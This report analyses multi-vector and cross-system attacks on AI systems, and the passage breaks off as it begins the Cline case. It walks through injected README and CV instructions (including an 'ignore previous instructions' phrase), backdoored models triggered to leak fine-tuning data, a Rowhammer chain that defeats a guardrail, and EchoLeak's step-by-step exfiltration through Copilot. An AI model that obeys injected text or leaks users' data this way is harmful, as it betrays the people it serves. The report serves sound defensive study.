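# Multi-vector and cross-system attacks on AI systems, and how attack taxonomies classify them

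## What makes an attack multi-vector or cross-system?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong results, reveal information or stop working. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years, and for most of that time the target was a single model, such as a spam filter or an image classifier. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, now usually run as part of a larger system. Companies connect them to mailboxes, document stores, databases and code repositories, and let them act there. A cross-system attack enters through one of these systems and takes effect in another. A multi-vector attack combines different kinds of method, such as tricking the model and exploiting an ordinary software flaw.

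This report covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks that people carry out with AI, such as using a chatbot to write phishing letters. A criminal who hides an instruction in an email so that the recipient's mail assistant forwards the whole inbox is attacking an AI system. If the attacker then uses the assistant against somebody else, the case is still included because the attacker had to subvert an AI system first.

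### A linked AI system and its trust boundaries

When an employee asks an AI office assistant what a supplier quoted last month, the software first passes the question through a guardrail, a separate filter or model that screens text for hostile or forbidden content. A retriever then searches an index of the company's documents and mail and copies the closest matching passages into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives the question, the passages, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any notes saved from earlier conversations as one long text. It then either answers or requests a tool, which is a function the software can run, such as sending mail, querying a database or executing code. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The software runs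 the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A program that repeats this loop and lets the model's output determine the actions is an agent, and one of its tools may let it communicate with another agent.

In *SoK*, a review of agent security, Dehghantanha (2026) gives much the same description but adds an optional planner in front that breaks the user's goal into steps. From here on, "AI component" means the model together with the software that feeds it input and acts on its output. A "linked system" is anything the AI component can read from, write to or command.

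A trust boundary is a point where data, authority or stored state passes between parties or programs that deserve different degrees of trust. The office assistant has at least five:

- Outside content enters the model's input. Anyone can send the employee a mail, and the retriever may later set it beside the employee's own question.
- The model's output becomes a command. Dehghantanha treats the model at this point as an untrusted code generator, whose output other software must check before anything runs.
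- A tool acts in a linked system. It usually carries the employee's or the company's credentials, so authority crosses here along with the data.
- The system stores something and reads it again later. In Dehghantanha's table of attack vectors an injected prompt lasts for a session, while text that gets into the retrieval index or the memory persists there.
- One agent passes a message to another, which may hold different permissions.

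A guardrail screens text only at the points where the developer put it, so other traffic goes unscreened unless it has its own check.

Dehghantanha illustrates the crossing with a hypothetical case. A user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant can browse the web and use a shell, a tool that runs operating-system commands. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's README file for any AI reading it to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The assistant copies the README into the model's input, the model treats the instruction as part of its task, and the shell runs the program. The attacker needs no password or bug in the shell because a single component has permission both to read the page and to run commands.

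### Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on models predates agents and comes from the field of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three main classes of attack on models that classify or predict.

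In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input without changing the model. Researchers put black and white stickers on road signs that people could still recognise, and a sign classifier misread them. Evasion attempts can also be simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which included face recognition. Some people wore masks, and others used pictures or videos of other people.

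A poisoning attack comes earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself. Spam filters were among the first targets, in work from 2008. A filter learns from the mail it receives, so a spammer who can get messages into the training set can train it to misclassify mail.

Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Attackers often infer this from the model's confidence, which is higher for records it was trained on. If the training set was one clinic's patient list, confirming that a person's record was in it reveals that they were a patient there.

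Prompt injection is a newer attack, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. The post gives the example of recruitment software that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, with the CV included in the same prompt. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that the system will process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system.

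The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older problem in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. David C accepts that developers can make injection harder by training a model to give some text priority or by marking the untrusted part, but doubts that anyone will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

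### The confused deputy

An injected sentence is dangerous because of the authority the rest of the system gives the model. It would do little damage if the model could only produce text. Computer security called this the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

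Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler collected statistics on the features people used, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills with debugging output.

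Hardy found problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could not block all writes to that directory, because a user might have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added a file. He thought the underlying problem was that the compiler acted on authority from both its owner and its user, but had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He preferred to give programs capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Users can then hand over only the rights they already have.

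Hardy's compiler was correct until somebody gave it a new permission. Similarly, a harmless mail assistant can become a worthwhile target when the company connects it to the payment system, even though nobody has changed the model. The compiler at least received the file name in a separate slot, to which its designers could attach a right, whereas a model receives the employee's request and the stranger's mail in one stream. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and passes on a rule of thumb from two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule is sound, but an assistant that reads mail from strangers would have to give up most of the powers people install it for.

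### Four terms that are easy to run together

The terms "multi-vector" and "cross-system" do not appear in the contents list or the index of attack types in NIST's taxonomy. The closest term there is "multi-stage injection", in which a first injected text sends the model to another page that contains more injections. Without an agreed definition from that source, this report has to define both terms itself.

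IBM's *What is an attack vector?* defines a vector as a pathway or method, and writers use the word for both. Dehghantanha's table lists vectors mostly by place of entry: prompt, retrieval index, tool, memory, supply chain. If every place of entry counted, an attacker who sent the same hidden instruction by email and in a shared document would have mounted a multi-vector attack, and the term would cover almost any persistent attacker. Here, an attack is multi-vector only if it uses two or more different kinds of method, such as poisoning plus evasion, or prompt injection plus a software flaw. Backdoor attacks are a borderline case, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a kind of poisoning, although the attacker must control the data at both stages. Whether it counts as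 one method or two depends on how narrowly a taxonomy defines its methods.

An attack is cross-system when the attacker enters through one system and causes damage in another. The definition of *attack surface* in NIST's security glossary covers both entry and damage, since it includes the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. In EchoLeak, a published and since patched cross-system attack, a hostile email led an office assistant to leak private data.

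A multi-stage attack is a sequence of steps, called a chain, in which each step makes the next possible. A multimodal attack works through more than one type of data, such as text and images. Vassilev and colleagues define their attack classes without regard to the type of data, so an evasion attack is still an evasion attack whether the attacker alters a picture, a sound or both. Four invented examples show how the terms differ.

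| Example | Multi-vector | Cross-system | Multi-stage | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer plants mislabelled mail in a filter's training data and also misspells telltale words in new mail, and either trick works without the other. | yes | no | no | no |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant delete rows from a database. | no | yes | yes | no |
| A user coaxes a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, then uses the wording to talk it out of its restrictions. | no | no | yes | no |
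| An attacker alters a photograph and its caption together, and a classifier that reads both mislabels the pair. | no | no | no | yes |

A cross-system attack nearly always has stages, because the attacker's influence has to enter one system before it can reach the next. But an attack can have stages without being cross-system, as the chatbot example shows.

Researchers have studied individual attacks more than how attacks combine. Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, catalogued more than thirty techniques against agents, from injected prompts to flaws in protocols such as MCP. They found that existing studies examined exploits in isolation, with no common framework for how the threats relate.

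### Taxonomy, knowledge base, risk list and kill chain

People use four kinds of scheme to describe attacks. The schemes serve different purposes, though people often compare them as if they were competing versions of the same thing.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is reasonable for a document about machine learning, but a multi-vector attack may involve both kinds of attack.

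The main knowledge base of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. MITRE (2023) describes it as a living collection of tactics and techniques, where a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage and a technique is the method for reaching it. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions. MITRE accepts realistic demonstrations by security teams as well as real attacks, so an entry does not always mean that a criminal has used the technique. ATLAS also changes fast, so any claim about what it lacks should include a date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, and a move to monthly releases.

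Risk lists help developers with limited time decide what to worry about first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer security community, publishes the best known. In December 2025, OWASP released its Top 10 for agentic applications, which it presents as the most critical risks facing such systems, chosen with the help of more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). A list of priorities does not need to place every attack in exactly one category, so entries may overlap and minor attacks may be left out.

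The kill chain is the only one of the four built around order, and it helps a defender judge how far an attack has got and where to stop it. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 Lockheed Martin paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, borrowed the idea from military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), gets its code to run (exploitation), installs a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel to control it (command and control) and only then pursues the real aim, usually data theft (actions on objectives). Hutchins and colleagues argued that a defender who blocks any one stage defeats the whole attempt, so intruders have no inherent advantage. The argument depends on every stage being necessary, because an attacker who can skip a blocked stage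 or reach the same point by another route can still succeed.

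## How are different kinds of attack combined against one AI system?

Most attacks on a model need something the attacker does not have at the start, so an attacker who combines methods uses one to supply what another lacks. Evasion, for example, is much easier to prepare with a copy of the model to practise on. A model can't leak a training record that it barely memorised. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, often depends on exact wording and can fail if other software rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model.

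### Copying a filter in order to fool it

Model extraction means querying a model many times and training a copy on its answers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a surrogate as a model whose parameters the attacker can read, and the target as the intended victim, whose parameters the attacker can't read. The extracted copy can serve as a surrogate for the original model. Inputs that fool the surrogate can also fool the target, which researchers call transferability. The attacker can therefore test inputs privately on the copy and send the target only the finished input. Extraction still takes queries, but none of them has to be hostile.

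In an early example from 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) records the exercise in five steps, starting with that discovery. The researchers next sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They then trained a neural network to predict one of these scores from the words in an email. The score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer. With this copy of the filter, they could test any text as often as they liked without Proofpoint seeing the attempts, and they used it to find words that raised or lowered the score. Finally, they wrote malicious emails that received good scores from the real filter.

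The weakness is listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes it as a way to build a "copy-cat" model and learn from it how to craft emails. Proofpoint disputed how much this achieved, writing in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, but it listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected and advised customers to stop the filter's headers from reaching outsiders in bounce messages.

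Proofpoint had an interest in a low rating, but its technical objection is good. The researchers had copied one component of a larger filter, and a copy goes out of date when the original changes. According to MITRE's record, they bypassed the live system. If Proofpoint's description is right, a good score from that component did not guarantee that an email would reach customers who ran both engines.

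The same pattern worked on machine translation. In another MITRE case, researchers queried public translation services, trained copies on the translations and used the copies to prepare inputs that made the real services change words, produce vulgar text or drop sentences. Attackers can also get a surrogate without extraction. Researchers attacking a detector of malicious network traffic trained a surrogate on about 60 million packet headers from another source and used it to prepare samples that got past the detector.

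More recent work has made copying a model easier. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attacker who uses an image-generating service to produce training pictures for the surrogate. This reduces the number of queries to the target and removes the need for real data, and the surrogate can be used for both extraction and evasion. For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) examines extraction through an interface that returns only text. A defender can alter this text to make it poor training material, and an adaptive attacker can rewrite it before training. The benchmark does not cover what an attacker might do with the copy. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lists some possibilities, including studying the copy offline and trying to recover private data from it, without the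 original service's access controls and usage limits.

### Poisoning a model so that it leaks

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) combines poisoning, which usually aims to make a model give wrong answers, with a privacy attack that makes the model reveal other people's training data. The attacker adds records to the training set once, before training, and can then only query the finished model. The poisoning strengthens the signal that the privacy attack detects.

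The attacker has to make the presence of the original record in the training set change the model's behaviour as much as possible. The attacker would learn nothing from adding many copies of the record, because the model would then recognise it whether or not the original was there. Tramèr and colleagues show this principle exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by majority vote among the most similar items in its training set.

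Suppose the vote uses three neighbours and the attacker wants to know whether a certain photo of a cat is in the set. The attacker adds the photo twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and adds a nearly identical photo labelled as a dog. The attacker then submits the photo and can tell from the returned label whether the original is in the set. If it is, the three closest matches are the original and its two copies, and "cat" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the near-duplicate is the third match and "dog" wins.

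Training a neural network involves chance, so such a clean test isn't possible, but a small amount of poisoned data still made the attacks much more effective. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their attack then detected a chosen image's presence in the training data 59% of the time, compared with 7% without poisoning, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. They also tried to recover a secret six-digit number from a language model trained on WikiText, a standard collection of text. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230. The records that had been safest before the poisoning lost the most protection.

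These results matter for companies that train a model jointly without showing each other their data. Cryptographic protocols can hide each party's records during training, but a party can follow the protocol exactly and still choose harmful records to contribute. When the attacker controlled half the training set, poisoning cut the error rate of membership inference on all the other party's records by a factor of eight.

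*Truth Serum* looked for the worst case, so the poisoned records did not have to look innocent. The attacker also had to be able to write to the victim's training set, which the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) considers hard to arrange. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, and that dataset is usually private and carefully chosen. The survey credits Wen and colleagues with the first attack that avoids this obstacle. They poisoned a model before its release. Once a victim had downloaded it and fine-tuned it on private data, they could use ordinary queries to test whether particular records had been in that data.

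Two later attacks use the same entry point to steal the data itself. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker trains a model to recite queries from its training data when it receives a secret instruction, then publishes the model. The model keeps this behavior after someone else fine-tunes it, so the instruction then makes it recite queries from that person's training data. The attacker can often find these fine-tuned models because developers tend to name the base model they started from. *RAGLeak* (2026) applies the idea to retrieval-augmented generation. A trigger in the question makes the poisoned model output the retrieved passages in encoded form, and without the trigger it answers normally. The attacker does not have to tamper with the retriever or the document store.

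Some companies collect fine-tuning data from their users, which lets strangers add to it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes ordinary questions and answers. For each question, the attacker adds a second exchange in which someone asks for a question on a topic and the reply is the attacker's own question. The attacker wants the model to learn to answer such requests with questions from its training set, including other people's. Once the model is deployed, the attacker asks it for questions across a long list of topics.

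With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attack recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama-3.1-8B. The best filter for finding the poisoned examples scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The attack still failed to recover more than nine in ten questions this closely. The "users'" questions came from public collections of mathematics and coding problems, so it is an open question how well the attack would recover personal conversations. Unlike the attacker in *Truth Serum*, this one needs no candidate list.

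Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, went after individual secrets. Their attacker knows the layout of a record, such as a form with a social security number, but not the number. The attacker adds decoy records with the same layout and random numbers. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, the measure of how poorly it predicts a given text, on every record. The attacker instead arranges for training to minimise

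total loss = loss on the honest records − *α* × loss on the decoys

where *α* sets how strongly the decoys count. Training therefore pushes the loss up for the decoy numbers and down for the true one, and the model can satisfy both demands only by memorising the true number as an exception. Changing the formula requires control over part of the training. A participant in federated learning has it, because each party there trains the shared model on its own machine. For attackers who can only contribute data, Al Mamun and colleagues constructed decoys that have nearly the same effect in normal training, using a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model. They report leakage of up to 100% of language-model secrets with control of training, and up to 86% with data alone.

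Tramèr and colleagues had pointed to differential privacy as a defence. This training method adds noise and limits how much any single record can change the model, and they note that its guarantee holds even for poisoned data. Al Mamun and colleagues confirmed that it stopped their model from producing the secret, but they could still recover the secret by comparing the model's loss on candidate numbers, because the true number stood out from its neighbours. I don't think this contradicts the guarantee, because its strength depends on how much noise is added. Noise strong enough to stop the comparison also made the model much less useful. The comparison also needs an interface that reports losses, which a service returning only text does not provide.

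Poisoning can also work against a privacy attack. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned training sets so that membership tests gave the wrong answer about a chosen text. Existing tests then performed much worse than random guessing. A poisoned training set is therefore not, by itself, evidence that private data leaked.

### Splitting a request between text and image

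An attacker can split a harmful request between text and a picture if the model reads both. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) describes a type of attack in which neither part is harmful alone. The text contains the action and the picture contains its object, so a filter that checks them separately may pass both.

In *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), the attacker alters an innocent-looking picture until the model's vision encoder, which converts pictures into numbers for the language model, represents it much as it would a forbidden picture. A generic prompt then asks the model to act on what it sees. The attacker needs access to an encoder such as CLIP but not to the language model, so the method can work on commercial systems whose internals are secret. The attack is multi-vector as well as multimodal because the altered picture is a form of evasion and the prompt completes a jailbreak. Splitting a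 sentence between a caption and a picture is harder to classify as multi-vector, because the attacker uses the same technique on both types of data.

An attacker can also split a harmful picture into pieces. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports that recent models mostly resisted harmful pictures sent whole, but that sending the same pictures in pieces worked more often. The most successful attacks used an intermediate number of pieces, because smaller pieces look more harmless but are also harder for the model to understand.

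### Software flaws that give a model attack its opening

The attackers in the previous examples worked through data the model was meant to receive. An ordinary network intrusion can also give attackers files that they could not get by querying the model. In a 2020 exercise recorded by MITRE, Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to test them, used a valid account to enter the network of an internal service. The team took the model file and the training data, so it did not have to build an approximate copy of the model from scores, as Silent Break's researchers had. It then prepared evasive inputs and submitted them through an exposed interface.

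Malicious code can also control what a model memorises. Attacks like *Truth Serum* require the attacker to know the target in advance, and poisoned model weights are poor at capturing random strings. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack placed in the code distributed with a model. When someone fine-tunes the model on their own machine, the code searches the training data for secrets and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger.

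In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tried to combine attacks systematically. They call each usable weakness an attack gadget. They collected 100 papers from the past five years on attacks against models, 100 CVE entries for AI frameworks, packages and libraries, and hardware attacks. Given the attacker's goal and capabilities, a language model proposes gadgets, tries them on the system under test and replaces those that fail, until a chain of gadgets works or time runs out.

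The goal is to violate one of five security properties:

- Confidentiality: secrets such as training data, model parameters and database entries do not leak.
- Integrity: nobody tampers with the components, their data or the connections between them.
- Safety: the system does not produce harmful or incorrect content.
- Availability: nobody can crash, delay or exhaust the system.
- Authorization: nobody gains access that they should not have.

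An attacker starts with one of three levels of power. A remote attacker can only send queries or add files through the public interface. A privileged attacker controls some part of the system, such as a model's training data, the database or the scheduling software. A hardware attacker can exploit the machines themselves, sometimes using physical devices attached to them. A remote attacker who exploits an access-control flaw can become a privileged one.

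One of their chains combines a software flaw with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants false passages where a model will retrieve and repeat them. PoisonedRAG needs write access to the database or to a public source that feeds it, such as Wikipedia. Banerjee and colleagues' search found a flaw in LangChain, a widely used framework for building such systems, that lets a crafted prompt run commands on the database. An attacker who can only ask questions can use this flaw to change the documents behind the answers.

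The abstract of *Cascade* describes a related demonstration in which an altered knowledge database redirects an agent to send a user's sensitive data to a malicious application. This is plausible, because an agent that takes directions from retrieved text can follow a false entry to the wrong tool, but the paper contains no matching experiment. Besides the LangChain chain, which spreads misinformation, the closest case is a malicious Python package that the researchers inserted into a model of the kind shared on Hugging Face. The package sent users' queries to an outside server, but the experiment involved no altered database or redirected agent. The attack described in the abstract should count as a proposal until someone publishes the details.

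### Rowhammer against a guardrail

The other demonstration takes up most of the paper and adds a hardware fault. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. Rapid, repeated access to one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change memory that it has no permission to write to. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes Rowhammer among eleven major attacks on AI systems.

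Banerjee and colleagues attacked a chat system with two protections in front of the model that writes the answers (the generator). A query enhancer rewrites each prompt, which tends to change the exact wording a jailbreak needs. A guardrail model then judges whether the prompt is safe. The guardrail was worth attacking because in their tests it stopped 63% of the harmful prompts that the generator had failed to refuse.

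The attacker first crashes the query enhancer through a code-injection flaw, which lets an outsider run code on the machine. Designers often treat the enhancer as optional, so if it fails, the system passes the prompt on unchanged and the jailbreak wording survives. The guardrail would still block that wording, but the system keeps separate copies of the prompt for the guardrail and the generator. The attacker changes only the guardrail's copy, so the guardrail approves it while the generator still receives the jailbreak. Finally, an optimised suffix on the prompt overcomes the generator's training to refuse.

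The researchers used 50 harmful prompts to compare three ways of changing the guardrail's copy of each prompt. The first flipped a bit in the word that revealed the prompt as harmful, turning it into a different word, and the guardrail approved the prompt 82% of the time. The second used the attention mask, a list of numbers that determines which words a model reads and which it ignores. Making the guardrail ignore the revealing word worked 72% of the time. The third greatly raised the mask value of a random word, so that it outweighed the rest, and worked 94% of the time. The third method also requires the least of the attacker, who doesn't need to know which word is dangerous, because most words in a harmful prompt are harmless and a random choice usually picks one of them.

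Much of the chain was never run on real hardware, as the following table shows.

| Step | What the researchers tested | What they assumed or took from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the query enhancer | They report no success rate. | Known flaws in common frameworks would allow it, and the system would carry on without the enhancer. |
| Change the guardrail's copy | They injected the faults with software and recorded the guardrail's verdicts. | Rowhammer would flip the required bit 97.3% or 99.3% of the time, according to earlier papers. |
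| Jailbreak the generator | They searched for suffixes with full access to a model's parameters. | Suffixes found on a public model would also work on a private one. |

The published success rates for the whole chain, between 57% and 77%, are the product of the last two steps' figures and leave out the crash. The guardrail results are still useful because they show that a very small change to the guardrail's input can reverse its verdict, but they don't show that an attacker could make that change in a working cloud service.

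The attacker in this scenario rents computing power from the same cloud provider, gets their own program placed on the same physical machine as the guardrail, and knows how the system is put together. They are not an administrator and have no physical access to the machines. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research on achieving such placement in public clouds and on Rowhammer attacks between virtual machines, so both are plausible. Sharing a machine is not enough, however, because the attacker's memory must also lie next to the guardrail's, and the bit flip must hit the right few bytes while the guardrail is evaluating the prompt.

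The borrowed probabilities probably overstate the chance that this step succeeds. One comes from a paper on planting a backdoor in a neural network by flipping a bit in its parameters, which stay in memory for as long as the service runs, whereas a prompt is there only briefly. The other comes from Phoenix, an attack on DDR5 main memory, but a guardrail of this size (eight billion parameters) would normally run on a graphics processor with its own memory. The attacker would have to flip the bit before the prompt was copied there, or use a version of Rowhammer that works on that memory. An attacker can retry, but every failure sends another harmful prompt to a working guardrail, which may attract attention. Banerjee and colleagues themselves call precise control of the faults challenging in practice.

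They also point out that the fault need not come from hardware. A bug that lets a program write outside its allotted memory could change the same bytes, and so could a malicious network device that alters the prompt in transit. The software bug seems the more likely route for most attackers, because they would not have to share a machine with the guardrail.

Physical access is more plausible when the AI system runs in a robot or another device outside a data centre. Banerjee and colleagues describe an attacker who attaches equipment to the connections between a machine's components and reads the model's confidence scores as they pass. Without these scores, an attacker attempting membership inference usually has to train imitation models first. The hardware attack provides the scores even if the public interface never shows them. Banerjee and colleagues do not report testing this combination,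 but a device's owner could attempt it without sharing a cloud server with anyone.

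## How does an attack pass from an AI component into the systems linked to it?

The model was the target in most of the combined attacks described so far, but in EchoLeak and the compromise of the coding tool Cline, it was an early step toward another target.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later study by outside researchers, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June.

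Copilot answers only employees, but it reads what outsiders send them, so the attacker needs no account at the company. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question, which Copilot users do during a normal working day.

| Step | Component | Boundary crossed | Protection that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: a hostile email passes the injection filter | Microsoft's classifiers for injected prompts | Outside mail joins the material Copilot can use | The classifiers did not recognise the instructions |
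| E2: the assistant retrieves it | Copilot's retriever | Outside text enters the model's input, beside internal documents | No rule kept outside mail away from questions about internal matters |
| E3: the model follows it and selects private data | The language model | A stranger's text gains the use of the employee's right to read | No further check after the classifiers |
| E4: the output carries the data in a link | The filter that removes external links from answers | The model's output becomes something the chat page loads | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link |
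| E5: a permitted service fetches the link | The browser and a Microsoft Teams service | The data leaves the company | The list of permitted addresses included a service that fetches other addresses |

The researchers got past the classifiers in E1 by writing the email as if its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data, since an injected prompt can be about any subject and in any tone or language. More data would help only up to a point, because office mail is full of requests to collect, summarise and forward things, and a filter that blocked them all would block much of the mail people need.

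For E2, Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. Ravia assumes that Copilot's retriever compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A short email would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one in sections, each disguised as a guide to a common staff matter such as leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. A retriever usually splits a long text into pieces, so each section could match a question separately.

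They had also considered changing characters at random, which leaves a text readable to a language model but can move its embedding far from the original. On one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. They did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not design copies to cover the likely questions. Ravia reports that the plainer method worked for questions on various topics but does not give a success rate.

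In E3, the email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input. The attacker could not name a file to steal, because the model could pass on only the conversation so far, the documents it had fetched for the employee's question, and details such as names that the system loads in advance. An employee who asked about the office holidays would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned merger. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent, and compares it to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged one to reach protected files. That is the confused deputy problem, with Copilot in place of Hardy's compiler.

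The email also told the model to add what it had found to the end of a web address on the attacker's server (E4). Requesting that address would send the data to the attacker, because the server records each request. Copilot's filter removed external links written in the usual form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but it did not recognise Markdown's alternative form, which puts the address on a separate line. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had the model produce an image instead, which browsers load automatically.

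The last obstacle was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the Copilot page may load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include many Microsoft services. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server (E5). The email also contained an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it among its sources.

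The five steps leave out the employee's question, which comes between E1 and E2 and is necessary for the attack. They also combine two requests in E5, one from the browser, which starts the transfer, and one from the permitted service, which relays it. Ravia does not say whether the classifiers checked the email on arrival or only when Copilot retrieved it, so E1 and E2 may have happened together. By the definitions used here, EchoLeak is multi-vector as well as cross-system, because it combines prompt injection with an ordinary web weakness in the list of permitted addresses.

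The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes Microsoft's brief advisory as describing "AI command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The article reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral later called EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, although their own timeline records no exploitation in the wild. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration", which contradicts both Microsoft and the discoverers. The researchers had a working attack on the real product, but nobody has shown that a criminal had one.

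Reddy and Gujral worked only from public documents, so their agreement with Ravia about the steps does not confirm them independently. They also rate eight defences against each part of the attack in a table. They write that a tick means full coverage "in our tests", but elsewhere they say they ran no experiments, so the ratings are best read as informed guesses. They expect a stricter list of permitted addresses to stop the automatic leak even if the model still follows the email. If they are right, a defender could break this chain without making the model harder to fool.

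Willison (2025) considered the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products, where injected text makes a model put private data into a link. Such attacks require access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Ravia makes a narrower claim, that this was the first attack on a major AI product that did not depend on any specific behaviour by the victim. Both can be right, and Willison's version is the more useful warning for someone building a different assistant.

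### Cline: from an issue title to a published package

EchoLeak could only read data, but in the Cline case a line of text apparently led to unwanted software on thousands of computers. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, because the attacker alters software at its source and users install the altered version themselves.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. Its maintainers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request). On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and give a first response. The software copied the issue's title straight into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), a blog post by the security researcher Adnan Khan, made the flaw public.

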